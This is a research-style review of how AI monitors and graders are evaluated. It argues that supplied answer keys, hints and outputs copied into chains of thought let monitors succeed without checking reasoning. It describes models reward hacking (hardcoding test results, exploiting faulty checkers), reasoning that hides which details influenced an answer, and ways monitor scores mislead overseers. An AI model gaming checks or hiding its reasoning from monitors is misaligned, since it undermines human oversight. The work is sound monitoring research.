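If the answer appears in only a few places, an experimenter can delete each statement of it and keep the reasoning between them. Deletion tends to overstate the argument's value, because the gaps and nearby numbers can still reveal the answer. Cutting the text short tends to understate that value, so using both edits on the same texts gives a rough range. For the baker's chain, deletion leaves "6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 47 =" and cutting leaves "6 × 12 = 72."

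## Monitors that are given the correct answer

Hiding a text's conclusion from a judge achieves little if the experimenter also supplies the correct answer. Many tests of error-finding monitors supply it, because benchmarks come with answer keys. If the baker's chain says that 6 × 12 = 82 and so ends in 35, a monitor given the correct answer, 25, can report an error by comparing the two answers instead of checking the arithmetic. Yeadon and colleagues measured how much of a monitor's apparent skill comes from this comparison.

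### The physics experiment

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. The researchers kept 79 physics questions that have one exact answer and require several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution in numbered steps to every question, which gave 237 solutions. All the errors were the models' own. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but faulty reasoning.

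A monitor had to decide whether a solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. This is the earliest step that asserts something false about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier steps. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, and neither is leaving out a proof. A false statement made along the way is an error even if a later step corrects it. For example, if an object falls from height R, but step 2 uses 2R by mistake and a separate slip in step 7 determines the final answer, the first false step is step 2. Annotators therefore don't have to make the harder judgement of which mistake caused the wrong answer.

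Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled all 237 and reconsidered its labels after objections from GPT-5.5. The lead author then settled disagreements between the two sets without seeing which source each label came from. The physicists and Claude agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution they had both labelled contained an error. When both named a false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

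Eight monitors, ranging from the small open model Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, judged the solutions under four main conditions. In the blind condition, they saw only the question and the solution. In the hint condition, they also saw the correct answer, labeled in the prompt as unverified and possibly wrong. In the certified condition, they saw the same answer labeled "known correct", with a warning that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step. In the revision condition, they saw their own blind verdict followed by the certified answer, and could change the verdict.

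### What the answer improved

| Average of eight monitors | Blind | Hint | Certified | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Share of errors located exactly | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.418 |

With the certified answer, monitors caught 83.6% of the faulty solutions, up from 61.9%, and passed 75.7% of the sound ones, up from 65.5%. From these figures alone, the answer appears to have made them much better at checking physics.

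The improvement in catching errors came from the solutions with wrong answers, where the share that monitors flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, the share fell by 0.083, with an uncertainty interval from −0.196 to +0.030. There is no sign that having the correct answer helped monitors with these 24 solutions, though the decline could be due to chance.

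Weak monitors did almost as well as strong ones when comparing answers was enough to catch the error. Qwen3-32B had a blind balanced accuracy of 0.528, barely above chance, while Fable 5 had 0.844. Given the certified answer, Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of the wrong-answer solutions and Fable 5 caught 98.8%.

Among the 154 solutions with correct answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. Monitors became more likely to pass any solution whose answer matched, so their accuracy improved on sound solutions but fell on faulty ones. The pattern was the same in the revision condition, where monitors who saw the certified answer flagged 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers that they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty solutions with correct answers that they had passed.

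Having the correct answer helped monitors locate errors, but it helped them more in detecting that a solution contained one. The share of errors they missed entirely fell from 38.3% to 16.5%. The share they located exactly rose by about 12 points, and the share they placed too late in the solution rose by about 14. Monitors would tend to place errors too late if they started at the wrong conclusion and worked backwards, but the experiment can't confirm that they do this. A monitor that flags more solutions will also pick the right step more often by luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, however, because the monitors' skill at locating errors rose from 0.199 to 0.306 on a scale where 0 is random placement and 1 is perfect.

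### A rule that reads no reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues compared the monitors with a rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the reference. The rule catches all 83 wrong-answer solutions, misses the other 24 faulty ones and passes all 130 sound ones:

share of faulty solutions caught = 83 / 107 = 0.776

share of sound solutions passed = 130 / 130 = 1

balanced accuracy = ½ (0.776 + 1) = 0.888

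The rule scores 0.888, higher than both the average for monitors given the certified answer (0.796) and the best blind monitor (0.844), even though it reads none of the steps and cannot locate errors. If a monitor with the reference answer scores below 0.888 on this test, that score alone is therefore no evidence that it can check reasoning.

Anyone can work out the same benchmark for another test set from its labels, before running a monitor. If every sound solution has a right answer, and a share s of the faulty ones have wrong answers, the rule's balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + s). Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, published the necessary counts for 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics collections:

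| | Faulty solutions | Faulty, with a wrong answer | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Right-answer solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 200 | 0.983 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 | 500 | 0.921 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 500 | 0.878 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 500 | 0.829 | 51.8% |

The rule would get these scores if someone turned ProcessBench into a yes-or-no test and gave the monitor the reference answers. The real benchmark guards against this by withholding the reference answer and, on faulty solutions, crediting the monitor only for naming the first faulty step. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions, so a rule that can't locate errors would score zero.

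### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The last column of the table shows that solutions with right answers contained errors more often on harder problems. Almost none of these solutions had an error in school arithmetic, but about half did in the hardest collection. Comparing answers therefore misses more errors as problems get harder, which is also when a human overseer most needs help.

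A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning in many ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions from a small Qwen model into types. In one, the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x. In another, it checks a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for all n. A "miracle step" is a run of invalid or disconnected steps followed abruptly by the correct expression. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a competition problem that Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly with no intermediate calculation.

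The definition of an error affects how common these cases seem. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) has a judge mark a solution as flawed if it skips intermediate steps, and ProcessBench counts missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues count only false statements. In their data, 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers (16%) contained an error. This figure isn't comparable with the 51.8% for Omni-MATH, because the definitions differ and the Omni-MATH figure comes from older and weaker models.

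Most of those 24 errors were harmless. Eight were in an abandoned line of reasoning or were corrected before the end, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the result. In one of these, the same wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out.

Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was for a question that asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does move down, but because the mute adds mass.

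The result for the 24 solutions is therefore weak evidence about serious flaws. The lead author also had to settle the labels for 16 of them, and the labelling process used the reference answers, which may have made it easier to overlook subtle errors in solutions with correct answers. An experiment that doesn't depend on these solutions provides stronger evidence.

### Swapping the certified answer

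Solutions with right and wrong answers also differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they kept each solution the same and changed only the answer labelled "known correct". They used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its interface does not let users reduce the randomness of its output.

In one version, the false certificate matched the solution's wrong conclusion. For the baker's faulty chain, this would mean telling the monitor that 35 is correct. Across 82 wrong-answer solutions, the share that monitors flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer and 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, so monitors did worse with the false certificate than with no reference.

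Some of the lost flags had correctly located the error. In 177 cases, a monitor working blind had named the exact first false step. Monitors passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true certificate, but 98 (55%) when given the matching false one.

In the other version, the researchers paired each of 50 sound solutions with a certificate for a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share flagged rose by 0.580. Of the 199 new flags, 165 (82.9%) were for a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. If the labels are right, these flags are false, but each includes a numbered step and a stated fault, which a reader could easily take as proof that the monitor had checked the work.

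Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to false certificates. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer solutions when blind, but only 26.8% when given a matching false certificate. Fable 5's rate fell from 83.3% to 19.2%. The least affected monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged nearly everything in every condition.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives earlier evidence of the same effect. Five language models marked answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. When the models were given no solution, the average error of their combined marks was 12.7% of the marks available. It was 8.3% with the official solution and 31.6% with a deliberately false one. In many cases, the models gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the false solution.

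The marking prompt told the models to compare each answer strictly with the supplied solution, so some of this deference came from following instructions. That explanation fits the later experiment less well, because its prompt told monitors not to merely check whether the final answer matched. The choice of score can also hide the damage. In the marking study, the rank correlation between the models' marks and human marks fell only from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77 with a false one.

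False certificates can also arise by accident. Of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept. A monitor given the uncorrected answers would tend to pass solutions that repeat the mistake and invent faults in correct ones.

### Whether trusting the answer is a mistake

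Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on a certified answer is "not necessarily irrational". In their data, 107 of all 237 solutions (45%) contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 that had a right answer (16%). A right answer is therefore a good reason for a monitor to rate an error as less likely. If a company has a reliable answer key and wants to find as many bad solutions as possible, it should give the monitor the key.

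But this defence doesn't justify everything the monitors did. 6 × 12 = 82 is false whatever the final answer is, so a monitor that correctly spots this error shouldn't withdraw the accusation because the final answer matches the key. In physics, steps are rarely this easy to check, and blind monitors often accused sound solutions, so some deference to the key may still be sensible. The main objection is still that the score mixes two abilities, and a monitor can't compare answers when there is no key.

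The swapped certificates show how much monitors depend on the reference, but not how well they would perform with a reliable one. All the errors were unintentional mistakes by models, so the figures don't predict how well monitors would catch deliberate sabotage. In the contradiction test, Fable 5 returned usable verdicts for only 38 of the 50 sound solutions, though excluding this model barely changes the average.

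### Which published evaluations are exposed

Supplying a reference answer is harmless when the task is to compare answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes AnswerAutoGrader, which extracts a model's final answer to an olympiad problem and compares it with the reference answer. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions, though this doesn't show that it can follow a proof.

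Graders of full proofs are more exposed to leakage. When a problem says "Prove that", the question already states the conclusion, so the reference solution reveals one valid proof of it. The grader can then compare the submitted proof with the reference instead of checking each step. The same paper's ProofAutoGrader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 models correlated with human grades at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. It sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs, as one would expect if a grader relies on comparison.

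A companion test, IMO-GradingBench, supplies only the problem and the proof. On this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right one of four grades 44.3% of the time, and the best model, o3, did so 54.0% of the time. Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the contrast with ProofAutoGrader's results. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out ProofAutoGrader's individual mistakes, and ProofAutoGrader also receives material that IMO-GradingBench leaves out. Answer leakage can therefore affect ProofAutoGrader's correlations, but not the IMO-GradingBench scores.

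Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested o3 as a grader with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. On a scale from 0 to 7, its average error was 1.68 with neither, 1.33 with the reference solution, 1.07 with the marking scheme and 0.96 with both. The paper's headline error of 0.926 comes from a grader given both, so it doesn't measure unaided grading, but the paper also reports the unaided figure. The experts who set the target grades also used the marking schemes, so part of the improvement may come from applying the same rules as the experts rather than from finding more errors.

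*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also reports results with and without the reference and marking scheme. It measures agreement with expert grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. In the main comparison, no model reached 0.70 even with the extra material, and the best score without it was 0.53. The material raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without it.

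The researchers made the 48 proofs in that test by planting errors in reference solutions. A grader with the original solution could therefore find the altered passages by comparing the texts, which makes the condition with the reference especially prone to answer leakage. MABGrader, the grading method that Ospanov and colleagues propose, needs a reference to work, so it has no blind score.

In another group of evaluations, a model has to find the step at which a team of AI agents went wrong. *ExComm* (2026) adapts the ProcessBench task for this but gives the critic a reference solution and answer, and the prompt includes a separate instruction for cases where the agent's final answer differs from the reference. The stated aim is to make the critic as accurate as possible. That is reasonable for a labelling tool, but the critic's accuracy would not show that it could find the same errors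 without the reference.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested models with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. Every record in their collection is of a failure, so the answer can't reveal whether something went wrong, but it can help show where. The main results for finding the faulty step in automatically built agent systems depend on it:

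| Faulty step found, GPT-4o | With the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole record at once | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| Repeated halving of the record | 24.0% | 16.6% |

Two of the three methods beat a random choice when given the correct answer, but none does without it. The paper's headline figure of 14.2% for the best method averages results from both conditions, along with results from a hand-built system on which the answer made little difference. The figure therefore partly depends on access to the answer, and readers who want to know how the method would work without it need to check the detailed results.

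*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark for the same task, also tests models with and without the correct answer, but provides the answer by default. Unless stated otherwise, its results come from models that had the answer.

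## Monitors that read a chain of thought to predict behaviour

Some monitors predict how a model behaves instead of grading its answer. For example, they might predict whether a program cheats on its tests or whether a hint changed the model's answer. These monitors usually work without an answer key, but they can still get the right label without following the reasoning. The prompt, the model's output, or a copy of that output in the chain of thought may reveal the label.

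### What the reasoning can add

Anwar and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring with four variables: the prompt X, the chain of thought Z, the output O and the property Y that the monitor has to predict. The prompt shapes the chain of thought, and both shape the output. The property depends only on the prompt and the output. Cheating on tests is one such property, because the cheat is either present in the program itself or absent from it.

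The gain, δ, is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

Here I(Y;Z|X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the property for a reader who already has the prompt. If it is zero, the chain of thought can't improve an ideal monitor's accuracy, though it may still help a weaker monitor by spelling out what the prompt already implies.

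Suppose a prompt asks for a function that doubles a number and includes two tests. Half of the time, the model cheats by storing the two expected results instead of doing the calculation. It states this plan in its chain of thought for 80% of the cheating programs and none of the honest ones. A monitor given only the prompt is right 50% of the time. Out of every 100 programs, a monitor that also reads the chain of thought catches 40 of the 50 cheating ones and passes all 50 honest ones, so it is right 90% of the time.

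The gain is therefore 0.40. The mutual information is 0.42, which gives an upper limit of 0.92 on the gain. This limit is too loose to be useful here, since the gain on a yes-or-no property cannot exceed 0.5. A small change to the proof halves the limit. The probabilities of any one outcome under two distributions differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, so δ is at most √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), or 0.46 in this example.

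A monitor that predicts better with the chain of thought than with the prompt alone hasn't necessarily used the model's reasoning, because the chain of thought may only quote the output or explain it after the fact. If the model drafted its whole program in the chain of thought, the ideal monitor would catch every cheating program by reading the code, and its gain over the prompt alone would rise to 0.50.

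A more demanding comparison is with a monitor that reads the output. If the property depends only on the prompt and the output, the chain of thought has nothing to add for a reader who has both, so I(Y;Z|X,O) = 0. The rule for adding up information then gives

I(Y;Z,O|X) = I(Y;O|X) + I(Y;Z|X,O) = I(Y;O|X)

A monitor that reads the output perfectly therefore does equally well with or without the reasoning. In the example, it sees the stored results in the program and is always right.

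Real monitors sometimes do better with the reasoning than with the output, as in experiments by Baker and colleagues and by Arnav and colleagues, which Anwar and colleagues cite. If the property is visible in the output, the monitor reading the output was weak. Suppose it recognises only half of the cheating programs and is therefore right 75% of the time. The monitor that reads the chain of thought is 15 points more accurate because a stated plan to cheat is easier to understand than the code. In terms of V-information, the chain of thought contains less information than the output but more information that this monitor can use. The chain of thought does help this monitor, but a stronger code reader might not need it.

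Even a perfect reader of the prompt and output can learn something new from the reasoning when the property to be predicted depends on what caused the output. Suppose the chess question about the bishop comes with the hint "A friend thinks the answer is no", and the model answers "no" in all 100 runs. In 60 runs it answers "no" because of the hint, and in the other 40 it would have answered "no" anyway. The prompt and output are identical every time, so a monitor that reads only those can be right at most 60 times, by attributing every answer to the hint. If the chain of thought openly relies on the hint in 45 of the 60 runs and in none of the 40, a monitor that reads it can be right 85 times by attributing only those 45 answers to the hint.

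### Three families of test

Many later studies use the tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three families of these tests. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor finds evidence that the change influenced the model. Process tests check whether a monitor can find a valid solution path behind a correct answer. Outcome-property tests check whether a monitor can detect a feature of the behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task.

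Guan and colleagues also test monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The difference in score between monitors that see everything and those that see only the actions and outputs is the best measure of what the reasoning adds. A high score from the chain of thought alone is harder to interpret because the chain may contain the output.

Each family has its own ways of giving away the label:

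| Family | Example of what the monitor must detect | What could reveal it without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A hint changed the answer | The prompt contains the hint, and the answer matches it |
| Process | The model used a certain theorem | The problem has only one usual method, or the right answer is almost unreachable without the theorem |
| Outcome property | A program cheats on tests that no honest program can pass | The program passes, or the chain of thought contains a copy of its code |

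A result is exposed to leakage if a monitor could have achieved it by one of these routes. It is partly protected if the design blocks some of them, and protected if leakage can't explain the result.

### Wrong hints and right hints

When a hint is wrong, the label is easy to infer from the answer, because a model rarely arrives at one particular wrong answer by chance. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) found that two small models gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, when no hint suggested it, less than 10% of the time on common-sense questions and less than 1% of the time on school arithmetic. A monitor can therefore flag every answer that matches a wrong hint and make few mistakes.

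This affects a large comparison of reasoning and answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight models and collected 10,506 cases in which the answer matched the hint. The hints included a professor's opinion and a supposedly leaked answer key. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked":

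| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases where such words appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B never used the words in its answers across 819 cases.

Young concludes that a monitor limited to the answer text misses more than half of all hint-influenced reasoning. That holds for a monitor that searches for particular words, but the result is weak evidence that monitors need the reasoning. Young counted a case as influenced whenever the answer matched the wrong hint, so a monitor that compared the answer with the hint in the prompt would catch all 10,506 cases without reading any reasoning.

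The word search also doesn't distinguish mentioning a hint from using it. Its list includes "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in any long chain of thought. Searching chains written without a hint would show how many matches are accidental. The study still provides good evidence that models refer to hints much more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

Ferreira and colleagues avoided the problem with wrong hints by suggesting the *correct* answer, as in "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted the model as relying on the hint only if its answer changed to match it. A matching answer alone doesn't show that the model relied on the hint, because the model may have found the answer unaided.

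They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to rely on hints at different rates. One version wrote out its reasoning and another gave only an answer. The score is AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random hint-reliant case as more suspicious than a random other case, so 0.5 is chance. The averages here combine the paper's scores on new datasets with the changes it reports from the original ones:

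| Average AUROC | Arithmetic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any answer that matches the hint (model with reasoning) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Trained monitor, reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Trained monitor, answer only (model without reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The scores in the last row are surprisingly high for monitors with no reasoning to read. These monitors may have learned which answers the model rarely reaches without help. The reasoning seems to add 5 points on arithmetic and nothing on common-sense questions, but the two rows concern different models. Testing monitors on the same model with and without its reasoning would give a cleaner comparison.

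Ferreira and colleagues also found that the monitors were picking up contradictions between the model's answer and its last calculated step. On arithmetic, these occurred in 79% of hint-reliant cases and 4% of the others. A rule that checked only for this contradiction would have a balanced accuracy of ½ (0.79 + 0.96) = 0.875, which is also its AUROC because the rule gives a yes-or-no output. An untrained Qwen3-14B monitor that read the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.88. The monitor may therefore have needed to do little more than compare two numbers, like the monitors that Yeadon and colleagues supplied with an answer key.

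Common-sense reasoning leaves fewer such contradictions. The model's chosen option was missing from its reasoning in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others. Replacing the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with text from a random question raised the trained monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is real evidence that only a monitor with access to the reasoning can see. It disappears if the model writes plausible support for the hinted answer. The correct hints partly protect the results, because with them monitors cannot find the label simply by comparing the hint with the answer, but monitors could still use other clues in the answers.

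### When no single run reveals the cause

With a right hint, no single run shows whether the hint made the difference. Guan and colleagues' score for intervention tests therefore compares how often the target answer occurs with the hint (p₁) and without it (p₀). If F is the share of target answers that the monitor attributes to the hint, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = min(1, F / R)

R is the smallest share of those answers that the hint could have caused. In the chess example, the model answers "no" in 100% of runs with the hint and 40% without it, so R is 0.6. A monitor that flags 45 of the 100 runs scores 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.

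This score assumes that every flag falls on a run where the hint mattered. Fu and colleagues prove that it is only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. They also derive a lower limit:

max(0, (F + R − 1) / R)

If the monitor placed 40 of its 45 flags on the 40 runs that would have ended in "no" anyway, it would catch only 5 of the other 60, so the lower limit is 0.08. The same data are therefore compatible with both a good monitor and a nearly useless one. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in a research note in October 2026.

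The two limits can lead to opposite conclusions. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how hints influenced them, then tested the models on MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that extends Guan and colleagues' tests to more tasks. One training method raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic questions with hints by 12.45 points when calculated with the upper limit, but lowered it by 6.22 with the lower one.

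Guan and colleagues' full score also counts false alarms, by multiplying the score above by

√(share of hinted runs without the target answer that the monitor passes × share of unhinted runs that it passes)

This doesn't protect against a monitor that sees the prompt and the answer. Such a monitor could flag exactly the hinted runs that give the target answer, and get a perfect score without reading any reasoning. In the chess example, it would wrongly attribute the answer to the hint in 40 of the 100 runs, but those mistakes don't count because the false-alarm terms cover only runs without a hint or without the target answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the score is not fully causal.

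Some uses of MonitorBench don't count false alarms. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses tasks that present the correct answer as the user's guess. The monitor has to flag a chain of thought that openly acknowledges the guess and relies on it. The paper's score is min(1, F / R), so a monitor that flagged every run would get the maximum score.

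The monitor's instructions are to look for explicit reliance on the guess, which guards against the shortcut only if the monitor follows them. On the logic task, three different models acting as monitors all agreed in over 90% of cases, but they could have agreed because they all used the same shortcut. Some chains are also hard to classify because the model solves the problem itself and uses the guess as an independent check.

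Small samples can also make a hint appear to help when it has no effect. Wang and colleagues ran each test instance four times and averaged scores over questions where the hint appeared to help. If a model gets a question right half the time and the hint has no effect, four runs with the hint will score higher than four runs without it 36% of the time. A monitor that correctly flagged nothing on a question included this way would score zero.

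High scores on these intervention tests are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the score of a monitor that sees only the prompt and answer. Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite MonitorBench, which reports that more capable models tend to score lower. Those models may explain themselves less fully, or their chains of thought may just repeat the hint less often.

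### Cases where the model needed its reasoning

A low score may be harmless if the model knew the answer before it began to write and the chain of thought is only a rationalisation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) redefines the score to exclude such cases. Its M₀ is Guan and colleagues' min(1, F / R). Its M₁ applies the same formula only to cases where the model gives the target answer less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately.

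This requires tasks that the model can't do immediately and is unlikely to get right by guessing. The researchers used two medical datasets, with 10 and 48 possible diagnoses, and a set of questions about which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in. To measure the influence of a detail such as the patient's sex, they deleted the sentence containing it and compared how often the model reached the right answer with and without that sentence.

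They kept only details that changed this rate by more than 8 percentage points. They used up to 1,000 chains of thought per condition to select these cases and a separate batch to score them, which reduces the small-sample problem. A language model then labelled each detail as not mentioned, merely mentioned or influential. Only "influential" counted, so a chain of thought got no credit for repeating the patient's details at the start.

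In the main experiments, which used Qwen3-8B, two details in the thyroid dataset scored close to zero on both M₀ and M₁: the patient's sex and a field called "query on thyroxine". Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine field at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. Sex and age also scored well below 1 on the other medical dataset. The scores for a family history of anaemia and for an athlete's host city were below 1 too, but their differences from 1 could be due to chance.

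The researchers then tested whether the two thyroid details could have affected the answer separately from the reasoning. In chains written without a detail, they added it at the point where the model had settled on its answer, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention it.

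Leakage can't explain these failures, because a revealing prompt or a copied output could raise the score but couldn't lower it towards zero. The main other explanation for the low scores is that the labelling model missed admissions in the text. For each failure, the researchers read ten chains in which the model had labelled the detail as not influential, and they agreed with every label.

A high M₁ would not have the same protection. Bürger and colleagues point out that the score ignores false alarms, so a model could get a perfect one by describing every detail as influential. Their experiments cover only harmless behaviour by models of up to 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often larger models hide the causes of dangerous behaviour.

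### Output copied into the chain of thought

Anwar and colleagues had particular reason to worry about copied outputs because they trained models with an extra reward for chains of thought that made the output more predictable. The easiest way for a model to earn that reward would be to write the output in its chain of thought and then repeat it.

The models could cheat in three settings: writing Python that worked only on the visible tests, giving a negative number that a faulty checker accepted as the answer to any maths problem, and translating a theorem into a valid but meaningless statement in the formal language Lean. The monitor saw the prompt and the chain of thought. The researchers removed every stretch of text that the chain shared with the output and ran the monitor again. The last column is what a monitor would score by always answering "no cheating", based on how often the models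 cheated near the end of training:

| Setting | Chains containing the whole output | Monitor accuracy | After removing copies | Always "no cheating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0% | 88.6% | 87.1% | 88% |
| Maths | 76.1% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Lean | 53.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 74% |

Removing the copies changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.54 points, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that direct copying doesn't explain why their training made the models easier to monitor. But the monitor was only about as accurate as a constant verdict in two of the settings and less accurate in the third, so it had little accuracy beyond that baseline to lose. The monitor doesn't always give the same verdict, since it was also right 92% of the time about a Python model that cheated in 96% of cases. Repeating the test with equal numbers of honest and cheating outputs would show more clearly whether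 the copies mattered.

Removing exact copies also leaves paraphrases in place, so it only partly prevents leakage. In Lean, much of the copying occurred because the model drafted a candidate statement in its chain of thought, typically starting 58% of the way through, and sometimes revised it before answering.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought repeated the answer at least twice, compared with 55.1% when the prompt explained that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The researchers saw little deliberate gaming and no meaningful change in the mutual information, but a monitor reading those chains would have had many more chances to copy the answer.

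### Tasks without shortcuts

Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable only if a monitor detects it on new cases more accurately than a baseline does. The result then depends on the baseline, which should be able to use every shortcut the task offers.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues say that a good test of methods for analysing chains of thought should, among other things, be free of confounders. One of their tasks is to predict whether a model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (word fragments). A long chain is more likely to be near its end, so a monitor could succeed by measuring length. To prevent this, they balanced the two outcomes within each 500-token length band. They also balanced the outcomes for each prompt, so that recognising the question would not help.

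Each label was based on 50 continuations from the same point, and only cases where at least 45 agreed were kept. GPT-5.2 did poorly as a monitor on this task. When it had to answer yes or no, in at least 97% of cases it predicted that the model would stop, although the true share was half.

Length can also distort comparisons between models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found similar monitorability for two Gemma models on Guan and colleagues' tests, but one of them wrote shorter chains of thought. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so the scores could differ if the chains were equally long. The model with the shorter chains also never misbehaved on the one available outcome-property dataset, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect.

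Balancing removes only the shortcuts that the researchers have thought of. If a classifier that only counts words predicts the behaviour well, it may have found others, because it can't follow an argument. On six of Ivanova and colleagues' nine tasks, either such a classifier or a probe of the model's internal activations beat every monitor that used GPT-5.2 to read the text. If a language model monitor does no better than a word count, its score is not evidence that it followed the reasoning.

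## Debate and consultancy experiments

Debate removes the simplest form of answer leakage by design. If two advisers argue about the bishop, one writes "The answer is no" and the other writes "The answer is yes", so a judge who wants to copy an answer still has to choose between them. However, the judge can do that without following either argument, by siding with the adviser who writes more fluently, sounds more confident or produces more quotations.

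In a consultancy, the judge hears only one conclusion. How often the judge would be right by copying it depends on who chooses the adviser's side, so the published comparisons between debate and consultancy are hard to interpret.

### Assigned sides and chosen sides

Suppose an adviser would choose the right answer to 85% of questions, and the judge always agrees with the adviser without checking anything. The judge scores 85% in open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend, but 50% if the experimenter assigns the adviser's side by tossing a coin.

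Most judges agree often, but not always. Let q be the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer, a the share of right advice that the judge follows, and b the share of wrong advice that the judge follows. Then

judge's accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose a judge follows a consultant's advice 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is assigned the right side half the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. If the consultant chooses its side and is right 85% of the time, the same judge's accuracy is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2, or about 80%. The difference comes entirely from q, the share of cases in which the consultant argues for the right answer.

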